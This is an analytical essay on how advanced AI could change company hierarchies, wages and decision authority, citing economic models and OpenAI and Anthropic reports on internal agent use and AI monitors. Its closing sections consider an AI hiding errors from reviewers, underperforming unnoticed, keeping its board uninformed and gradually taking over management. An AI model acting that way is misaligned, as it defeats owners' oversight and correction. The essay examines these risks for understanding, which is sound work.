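The best expert's pay rises to 2 with good AI and then halves when the AI becomes perfect. With AI that solves 85 per cent of problems, the expert supports about 13 agents, each working on one problem, and solves the 15 per cent that they can't, which comes to 2 problems. With AI that solves 99 per cent, the expert supports 200 agents and solves the remaining 1 per cent, again 2 problems. As the AI improves, the expert can support a larger team, as long as there are still some problems the AI can't solve. Once it can solve them all, the expert is worth no more than one AI agent. So a company's top specialists might become more valuable right up to the point where it no longer needed their knowledge.

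This result depends on agents recognising when they are stuck and on competition among firms that all rent the same AI. A sole owner of the AI could charge more for its help and keep much of what the table shows as wages.

In the third column of wages, everyone still has a job because there are more worthwhile problems than people and AI agents together can attempt. But the old hierarchy is reversed, with people making the first attempt and the AI answering their questions. The model doesn't guarantee that such a job pays enough to live on. If the computing power needed to replace someone costs less than that person's living expenses, the job is unlikely to last.

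In the last column, computing power exceeds the opportunities to use it, so its price falls to zero. Ide and Talamàs find that everyone less knowledgeable than the AI then becomes unemployed. If the AI is very good but not superintelligent, a few people stay on to handle the problems it can't solve. A superintelligence leaves no such problems, and Garicano describes the outcome as "no human contribution", leaving open whether that would be a dystopia or a utopia. If the AI may only advise, he instead expects a "great compression", in which everybody works with it and produces the same.

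### Other reasons to keep people

The other grounds for keeping a human layer, such as legal duty, have little to do with problem-solving ability. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that says it is not a prediction, describes companies that have no human managers but keep human boards because almost every country still requires them. In this history, many countries also required human officers until recently, and several still do. The people in these posts increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. Such a layer exists because of authority and responsibility, regardless of how much it actually decides.

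Customers may also want to deal with a person. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat this as one of the risks that a company has to add to the price of AI. In their model, an AI agent should replace a person only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C′ and C are the costs of the AI and the person, R′ and R are the risks each brings, and λ is how much the company cares about risk. The AI's risks include unreliable work, breaches of regulation and damage to the company's reputation. A superintelligence should make fewer mistakes, which lowers the first of these. However, it might do nothing about a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription, or about clients who refuse to discuss a bereavement with a machine.

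People may also know things that the AI has had no chance to learn. Chatterji and colleagues expect knowledge specific to one firm to become more valuable as general intelligence gets cheaper. A salesperson may have noticed over lunch that a client is unhappy, which an AI that wasn't there couldn't work out by reasoning. But once the salesperson reports it, every copy of the AI can use it. This is a reason to employ people only while they keep finding things out first, and it is a stronger reason to keep staff who meet customers and suppliers than to keep a layer of managers.

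### Which layers go first

Banerjee and colleagues find that AI would replace middle managers first, as people often expect, only under particular conditions. They assume that the cost of a human manager rises by a fixed proportion with each step up the hierarchy, and that the cost of an AI manager rises no faster. Suppose there are three layers of managers, a line worker costs 1 whether human or AI, and costs rise by 30 per cent a step for people and 15 per cent for AI. Human managers then cost 1.30, 1.69 and 2.20 from the lowest layer to the top, while AI managers cost 1.15, 1.32 and 1.52. The saving from replacing a manager with AI therefore rises from 0.15 in the lowest layer to 0.68 at the top.

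If cost were the only consideration, the company should therefore replace its chief executive first. Middle managers are the most exposed only if replacement also becomes less feasible higher up, and if the trends in cost and feasibility meet a condition that Banerjee and colleagues call single crossing. That seems plausible for today's AI, since strategy is harder to automate than scheduling. A superintelligence could do both, so top executives would be protected mainly by law, trust and the owners' wish to stay in charge.

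Banerjee and colleagues' model also predicts that AI will replace skilled line workers before unskilled ones, because pay rises with skill and, above some skill level, an AI of given ability and cost is cheaper than a person. Ide and Talamàs, by contrast, find that basic AI takes over routine work first. The results differ because Ide and Talamàs treat skilled people as able to solve more problems, while Banerjee and colleagues compare the cost of getting a given task done. The cost comparison fits a superintelligence better, since it can do any intellectual task. A company would then save the most by replacing its highest-paid people, unless the risks of replacing them were also the greatest.

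The same model is weaker evidence that companies will have fewer layers. A company with 1,000 line workers and three layers of managers, each supervising ten people, has 111 managers. With two layers and about 32 people to each manager, it needs only 33. Banerjee and colleagues prove that AI will not make the best hierarchy deeper and may make it shallower, but they assume that the company can remove a layer without raising its costs, which is most of what needs to be shown. They acknowledge this, and that their model leaves out how managers acquire knowledge, take on hard problems and hold the right to decide.

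*Looking back from 2041* describes a more gradual change. In this scenario, companies first record what they want from each task and reshape the work so that software can do it. Human managers oversee the automated work until AI can do most of the oversight too. By the later 2030s, many companies have a human board, some human staff for tasks that suit people, and nobody in between. One reader pointed out that management consists of several different jobs, and that a small firm might use a mediocre AI to track project deadlines long before it let one set strategy. Chatterji and colleagues add that companies can delegate work to machines more easily when they can state and measure its goal, which also suggests that AI will take over parts of a manager's job before it takes over the whole job.

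### Knowledge that machines can't explain

Companies also store knowledge, and much of it is hard to write down. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita Electric were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough baked unevenly. X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by a baker didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year, the engineers had built that motion into the machine. The story comes from a 1991 essay by Ikujiro Nonaka. Chatterji and colleagues use it to show how a firm turns one person's tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, into something everyone there can use.

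AI models have a counterpart, which Chatterji and colleagues call machine-tacit knowledge. A model may have learned to recognise a failing supplier by a rule that neither it nor anyone else can state. Unlike the baker's skill, this knowledge is stored in the model's weights, so a company can pass it to another machine by copying a file.

This would change how a company keeps knowledge, because an experienced employee who leaves takes much of it along, while a model's weights stay with the company. Chatterji and colleagues think writing knowledge down may matter less, because machines can share what they know without it, or more, because people still have to understand and act on what the machines know. They regard interpretability research, which tries to make a model's internal workings understandable to people, as a new way of doing what Tanaka did. If this research fails, a company could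 own a great deal of knowledge that its staff couldn't check or use without the AI.

### The fully automated firm

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel takes copying much further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, each able to do basically anything a person can. He says he is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

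He imagines that a company with one outstanding AI engineer could make a million copies of it. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together and assign them to a thousand projects. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would sit above them and learn from everything they take in. It would produce specialised versions of itself by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce much of what a larger one can do. It would then merge what those versions had learned back into itself, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights.

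Some of these changes would remove real limits on human companies. A chief executive today sees filtered reports and can't follow thousands of decisions. Patel also argues that human firms can't reproduce themselves because nobody can copy their staff or culture, but an automated firm could copy a successful division exactly.

Running the central model would be expensive. Patel suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year on it, or $500,000 for each of the 200,000 employees he assumes it has. He thinks this could be worthwhile because one strategic insight might be worth billions. Fifty insights worth $2 billion each would cover the annual cost, but nobody knows whether more computing power would keep producing them at that rate. If it did, computing power would still be scarce, and in Ide and Talamàs's model people keep some economic value when it is scarce.

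The expense would also bring back a knowledge hierarchy, this time made of AIs. If the central model costs $100 per problem, sending it 100 problems costs $10,000. If a small, distilled model costs $1 per problem and solves 80 per cent of them, trying it first costs $2,100, made up of $100 for the small model and $2,000 for the 20 problems it passes to the central one. Ide and Talamàs likewise find that weaker AI can remain in use alongside stronger AI if it needs much less computing power. The saving depends on the small model detecting its failures, since errors it doesn't detect would never reach the central model.

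Patel expects copies to have no conflict of interest with the company. That may not be enough, because in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, identical agents neglected harms outside their own part of the job. A more basic problem is that a manager who is an exact copy of the worker can recheck the work but is likely to miss the same mistakes. Human experts catch mistakes partly because they know things the workers don't. *Looking back from 2041* raises the same worry about many companies using the same management software, where a single event could trigger errors in all of them at once. Specialised versions would differ more, but merging them could remove the differences. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that people might still contribute variety.

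Patel himself raises another objection, taken from the writer Gwern Branwen. A company's internal plans need an outside test of whether they work, and in a market that test is profit and loss. A firm that does everything internally faces fewer outside prices and fewer rivals, so its plans can drift from what customers want without anyone noticing. It could make its departments compete for money and computing power, but the central model would choose the measures of success as well as the plans.

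A sufficiently capable AI might be able to work out what everyone wants and can supply without relying on market prices. Chatterji and colleagues call such a system an "omniscient planner" and limit their analysis to AI that falls short of it. They write that if one existed, firms might stop being a useful way to think about the economy. But they also note that dividing scarce resources among people with different and unlimited wants is a very hard computation, even for highly advanced systems.

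## What has changed inside the companies that build AI

No company has a fully automated staff like the one Patel imagines. The closest observable case is internal deployment, a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not it has released the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both published figures on it in 2026. At both companies, AI agents now run for more hours than people work, but people still set the goals and judge the results. Both companies sell these agents, so they have a reason to present them well.

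### From chatbots to agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) describes its employees' move from chatbots to Codex, an agent that it first built for programming. A chatbot usually answers one short question at a time, whereas an agent can work alone for minutes or hours. The paper measures the change in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Until August 2025, Codex generated less than 10 per cent of the average employee's tokens. Engineers had moved most of their use to Codex by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. By June, Codex was the main AI tool in every department.

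Codex accounted for more than 85 per cent of the average employee's output tokens and 99.8 per cent of the company's total. The second figure is higher because people who use Codex generate more text than people who don't. Median use in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the legal department's use rose to 13 times its November level. A 56-fold rise in use doesn't mean 56 times as much research, because an agent generates tokens at every step, including the steps that lead nowhere.

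People did work outside their job descriptions, which is the more interesting finding for how a company is organized. More than a quarter of what employees in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Someone in finance who needs a tool to clean up a set of accounts can have an agent write it. In a knowledge hierarchy, they would have sent the request to a specialist and waited.

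OpenAI also estimated how long a person would need to do the tasks given to Codex, but only for individual customers, not its own staff. By May, about 26 per cent of these customers had given Codex at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours. A language model made the estimates from the transcripts of a small random sample of users, and OpenAI treats them as a rough guide. They cover the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them.

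### Agent hours in OpenAI's research organisation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's research organisation, where use was growing faster than in other teams. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be lower.

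The best-known figure from September is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) converts the new figure into 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, and points out that many agents run at once. A researcher who leaves five agents running for five hours adds 25 agent-hours to the total, whether the agents find a way to improve the model or keep repeating the same failed test. "Researcher" here also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

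The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Researchers ran more experiments as they used Codex more, but the company's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without Codex, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

Changes in how researchers get help are easier to interpret. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Garicano's theory would predict this if AI took over the expert's job of answering questions.

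OpenAI announced at the same time that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters, since over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

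OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

That share is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because decisions can be written in few words. A one-sentence instruction to train the larger model could commit months of computing power, while the code to carry it out might run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision, planning might still be a small part of what they wrote. OpenAI's description of who decides is more informative. The company says people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and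 choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system, as when they paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

In November, OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a phrase for the uneven abilities of current AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave agents in October, the agents completed 46 per cent without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

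The median researcher's daily use of computing had also quadrupled since August, to $2,400. At that level of spending, the researcher's agents would cost an outside customer $600,000 a year, more than many companies pay a senior engineer. Agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Checking a run often means comparing numbers with what they should be, so it is easy to hand over. Inference code has to be correct and fast, and every customer's request depends on it. A company that gave agents inference code because they checked training runs well would soon have trouble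 with it.

The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they give agents only the tasks they expect to go well, the rate overstates the share of all research tasks that agents could complete. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise could come from better choices about what to delegate.

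The two October rates, 46 per cent for shorter tasks and 35 per cent for longer ones, give a rough idea of how success changes with task length. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, agents would have finished only about 21 per cent of the longer tasks. Perhaps agents that get through the first half are more likely to get through the second, or perhaps researchers choose longer tasks more carefully. Either way, multiplying the short-task rate would underestimate how well agents do on long projects.

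At a success rate of 46 per cent, somebody still has to find out which 54 per cent of attempts failed. OpenAI's interviewees complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

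OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the strongest agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. This shows that staff value the agents highly, but not that a team could lose 40 per cent of its people and do the same work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey about AI use. Its reasons included the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

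### More output than people can read at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own staff twice. The first study (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and included 53 interviews. The second, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), also covers sales, legal and other non-technical work. By August 2026, agents that employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 3.1, because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and the two companies count agents differently.

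Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that the best employees were simply the first to use the tools, but other causes could have contributed. For example, a salesperson who started using an agent in 2026 may have closed more deals partly because more companies wanted to buy Claude.

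The agents wrote more than people had time to read. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. If each agent kept writing as much, doubling the number of agents would fill the whole week. Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the chains of tasks they carry out. In Imas and colleagues' model, workers lose output as their attention spreads over more colleagues, and at Anthropic those colleagues are increasingly agents.

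Anthropic has also given part of the supervision to AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that one monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person. AI now does most of the filtering that several layers of supervisors would do in a human company, with people only in the top layer.

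These monitoring figures are among the measures Anthropic proposed in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Another measure estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

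To reach these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 types. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, according to The Rundown AI. The result could be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution, and a small change in the ratings could move a heavily weighted type of task from "collaborates" to "leads". The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too big for rating errors alone to explain, but the exact level is uncertain.

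The study of employment also found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, adds that employees are spending more time in meetings. People still need to coordinate with each other, and agents may have increased that need by giving them more results to discuss.

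### Running time and research progress

The best outside evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Research did not become six times faster, even though AI agents worked six hours for each human hour. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

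The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers must therefore take part of the argument on trust. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and improvement may have been slower on vaguer ones.

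So much agent labour might only double the pace because agents speed up only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four hours deciding what to try and interpreting results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, so she gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her output. Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made this argument about reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing far more code. This limit holds only if extra code can't make up for less thinking. In practice, a researcher who can test ideas quickly may be able to choose among them less carefully.

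OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and slow down the rest. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Both views could be right if agents keep taking over the tasks that hold people back, as seems to have happened with technical support at OpenAI.

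### Hiring and productivity in ordinary firms

Other companies report a similar change in hiring. *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably had more success with AI than the average firm.

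Employment data weakly support the same conclusion. TechInformed describes a 2026 paper by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, that found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. The paper did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds for those jobs. Research from outside the company supports the finding about young workers, including *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Anthropic cites. In July 2026, McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market as a whole, according to Fortune (2026).

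One reason for the small effect is that most firms use AI for much less than it could do. An earlier estimate suggests that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 per cent in office work, but when Anthropic compared this with its own usage data, it found that people use Claude for much less. OpenAI and Anthropic give their staff easy access to the strongest agents and have reorganised their work around them, so their experience may show what other firms will go through later. But it may show only what happens when most of the work is software, which agents can write and test entirely on a computer.

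None of this evidence shows companies becoming flatter. A firm that hires fewer juniors and keeps everyone else has more senior people for each junior, at least for a while. The models of Banerjee and colleagues concern which posts a company would replace if it could choose freely, but real companies usually start with vacant posts. Leaving a post vacant is easier than dismissing a manager, and it doesn't require deciding who should take over the manager's authority.

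A randomised trial gives the clearest test of whether agents cause people to produce more. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet used coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code, its programming agent. Those given access used AI more for analysing data (42 per cent, against 35 per cent in the control group) and for checking whether their results held up (39 per cent against 28). After six months, they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

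Six months is short for a social science paper, so more may follow. But researchers who had chosen on their own to use agents did produce more than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work more highly. Part of the difference may come from the kind of person who adopts new tools early, so this comparison alone could overstate how much agents increase output. The same caution applies to every comparison between companies that embrace AI and companies that don't.

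The trial studied individual academics, who have no managers to reorganise their work and had the agents for only two months. The field experiments Garicano cites took place inside companies and used weaker AI, and the software developers in them completed about 26 per cent more tasks. In both cases, AI increased the number of things people started or finished, but by much less than the growth in agent hours at OpenAI and Anthropic might suggest.

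### From some tasks to every task

Most of the changes inside AI companies have happened because current AI is much better at some tasks than others. People spend their time on priorities and judgement because agents are worse at those. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers see "signs of life". A superintelligence would be better than people at these parts too, so the present division of labour is a poor guide to how a company that owned one would work.

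Simple extrapolation could therefore underestimate the change. In the researcher example, making half of her work ten times faster raised output to 1.8 times the original. Making the other half ten times faster too would raise it to ten times the original. The second speedup has a much larger effect than the first because no slow work remains. A company might see modest gains for years while agents improved at most tasks, then a sudden jump when they learned the last few. Rising demand for experienced staff would not protect them, since in Ide and Talamàs's model the best experts become more valuable only until the AI can solve everything they can.

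Extrapolation could also overestimate the change, because some delays don't depend on intelligence. If a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, instant thinking would make the project at most ten times faster. OpenAI already calls computing power a limit on its research and expects that limit to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. A drug company would still have to wait for patients to respond to a treatment, and a builder for concrete to set. Choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed, but nobody has measured by how much.

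The shortage of human attention is likely to get worse with a superintelligence. Anthropic's employees could in principle read what their agents write in half a week, and can still understand most of it. A superintelligence would produce more, and its most valuable work would be the hardest for the staff to judge. The company could either make it wait for human approval and lose much of its speed, or act on conclusions that no employee had checked.

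## Who decides when the AI knows better

A company that makes its superintelligence wait for human approval keeps the right to decide with people, but that right gives them little control if they can't judge what they are approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board that knows much less than its chief executive can still reject any proposal. But if the board and the chief executive have similar enough aims, the board does better to approve than to guess, so the chief executive has the real authority.

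In ordinary companies, the people formally in charge already don't always make the decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that top executives may dominate those boards, and that the executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. If a superintelligence advised the company, the same could happen with almost every decision at once.

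### A board and its adviser

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board and an adviser both look into a set of possible projects. The board finds out which project is best for the company with probability E, and the adviser finds out which one it prefers with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite. An uninformed board approves the adviser's proposal, which on average earns a share α of what the best project would earn. Looking into projects is costly, so the board weighs the cost against the chance of improving on the proposal. If the cost is BE²/2, where B is the profit from the best project, the board's best choice is

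E = 1 − αe

Suppose a human adviser is informed half the time and makes proposals that earn 80 per cent of the maximum. The board then informs itself in 60 per cent of cases, and the adviser decides in 20 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If an AI that is always informed replaces the adviser, and its proposals also earn 80 per cent of the maximum, the board keeps the same legal powers but informs itself in only 20 per cent of cases. The AI decides the other 80 per cent. If the AI's proposals are also four times as hard to check, it decides 95 per cent.

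Under the model, the board also has a reason to keep those powers. The main benefit of giving a subordinate formal authority is that people work harder on proposals nobody can overrule. An AI that investigates equally hard either way doesn't need this encouragement, so the company would gain little from giving it formal authority, except where waiting for approval takes too long.

### Why real authority might pass to the AI

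The argument that real authority passes to a superintelligence has three premises: its advice is better than the board's judgement, people are slow to check that advice, and rivals that check less move faster. Each company therefore checks less and less, until approval is a formality. *A model of the final phase*, a forum post, extends this argument and proposes that AIs will gradually take over management of the companies that own them. It suggests imagining each leading AI company with its AI in place of its chief executive. Its only support is a guess that these executives already consult their models on strategy.

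An AI smarter than people at every intellectual task would by definition give better advice on those tasks, but advice is only better relative to some aim. The AI could work out how much closing a factory would save and how it would affect the town, but how much profit the owners should give up to keep it open depends on what they want. A board could in principle keep control of the company's aims and leave the means to the AI. However, most proposals involve both aims and means, and an AI that chooses which options the board sees influences both.

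Checking is slow in some important cases. Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the interface through which customers' programs reach its models in a different programming language. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), the AI coding took a week and the verification took months. Other work is quick to check even if it was hard to produce, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. Corporate strategy is among the slowest work to check, because a company can test a plan to enter a new industry only by trying it, and the results may take years.

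The effect of competition depends on how long a decision stays valuable. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will be obsolete after a time T, where checking delays the launch. In the simplest version, with a constant chance λ per week of finding the answer and no discounting of future profits, the board should approve at once if

α/(1−α) > λT

If checking takes ten weeks on average, λ is 0.1. For a product with a life of 52 weeks and proposals that earn 80 per cent of the maximum, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5.2, so the board should check for up to 12 weeks. If faster rivals shorten the product's life to 30 weeks, the right side falls to 3 and the board should approve without checking. With a 52-week life, the board should also approve without checking if it comes to trust the AI more and α rises to 0.9.

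But the verification at Anthropic is also evidence against the argument. The company was competing hard and still spent months on checking, presumably because a fault would have affected every customer. Where mistakes do serious damage, a company that checks less may lose its customers before it overtakes anyone. A sole owner of a superintelligence would have no equally fast rival, and a law requiring checks would slow all competitors together. The premise is strongest where several companies have similar systems and someone else suffers most of the harm from an error.

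A company can also check after the AI acts. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior evaluates the result and can stop the project at a cost. An AI could change prices every hour this way because the company can reverse a bad price the next day. The arrangement would work poorly for selling a division or releasing dangerous research, because nobody can take those back.

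Checking may also get harder if AI leaves fewer people who understand the whole system. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models workers whose jobs determine what they know. Specialists understand one area, while coordinators understand how several areas fit together. When AI takes over the coordinators' work, employment shifts towards narrower jobs, and fewer people understand the whole. Firms may choose this even for a small gain in productivity, because some of the harm from the lost understanding falls on others. Bonomi is concerned with voters, but a similar loss could affect boards, which recruit many of their directors from people who once ran large organisations.

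### When people should overrule the AI

Human review can make decisions worse even when it catches many errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half the errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 980 correct decisions. The review fixes 10 decisions and spoils 49, so the company ends up with 59 bad decisions instead of 20.

The company might still be right to keep the reviewer. The review prevents 10 errors and spoils 49 decisions, so it saves money if a missed error costs more than 4.9 times as much as a spoiled decision, leaving aside the reviewer's salary. If each error means a $1 million lawsuit and each spoiled decision means a $50,000 delay, the review saves $10 million and costs $2.45 million.

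The required ratio rises as the AI improves. With only two errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer fixes one and spoils about 50, so an error has to cost about 50 times as much as a spoiled decision for review to be worthwhile. Reviewing only the riskiest decisions can offset this. If the company in the original example could pick out 100 decisions that contained 15 of the 20 errors, the reviewer would fix 7.5 and spoil about four. Review would then improve the results even if both kinds of mistake cost the same.

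These sums hold only if the reviewer's chance of catching an error stays at one half. A superintelligence's unintentional mistakes would probably be harder to spot than a weaker system's. If the system were working against the company, it could put errors where the reviewer was least likely to find them, and the reviewer could catch almost none of them.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while creating content showed more promise. The AI in these studies is far behind today's, but a superintelligence would always be better than people at the task, which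 is the condition under which combining them hurt.

Later medical trials suggest that how people and AI work together matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors given difficult cases scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the doctor and the AI formed separate opinions before the AI compared them. Doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent this way, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, although its lead over the doctors working with it was not statistically significant. Better procedures closed much of the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone, but there was no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's results.

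IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people working with engines remained stronger than engines alone for some years. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in managing the machines. Engines kept improving, and a player who overrules a top engine today is usually making a mistake. The best engines have ratings above 3,500 on computer lists, while the human record is 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 600 points on one scale would give the weaker side an expected score of about 3 per cent.

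A chess player can trust an engine without understanding its moves because it has won thousands of games under fixed rules. A company could gather similar evidence about an AI that sets prices or approves refunds, but not about one that recommends mergers, because the company will never have thousands of comparable mergers to learn from. People can also learn from a stronger system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at positions that used those ideas. A board might improve its judgement in the same way, but much more slowly than the AI improved.

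### An agent whose work the owner can't judge

Theories of agency costs usually assume that an owner can't see how hard a manager works but can see the results. The owner therefore pays for results and dismisses managers who don't deliver them. This works less well when the manager is a superintelligence. Suppose it raises profits by 10 per cent when it could have raised them by 40. The board sees a record year and has no manager good enough to compare it with unless a rival owns a similar system.

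Pay may have no effect on an AI, which might want nothing that money buys. The company can dismiss the AI as long as it can switch the system off, but the replacement would be either a weaker system or a copy with the same aims. Shutting the AI down could also ruin a company that had rebuilt all its operations around it. The model in Aghion and Tirole covers part of this case, since its simplest version assumes a subordinate who doesn't respond to pay. The superior then has to rely on being well informed and on choosing a subordinate with similar aims.

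The boss needs the subordinate's help to be well informed, but in the model the subordinate gains from helping only if β > e, where β is the share of its own maximum benefit that it gets when the boss chooses, and e is its chance of being informed. A superintelligence's e is close to 1, so it would gain from helping the board to check its work only if its aims matched the board's almost perfectly. Otherwise it would do better to keep the board uninformed. A system trained to value honest reporting for its own sake would be an exception, because openness would be one of its aims.

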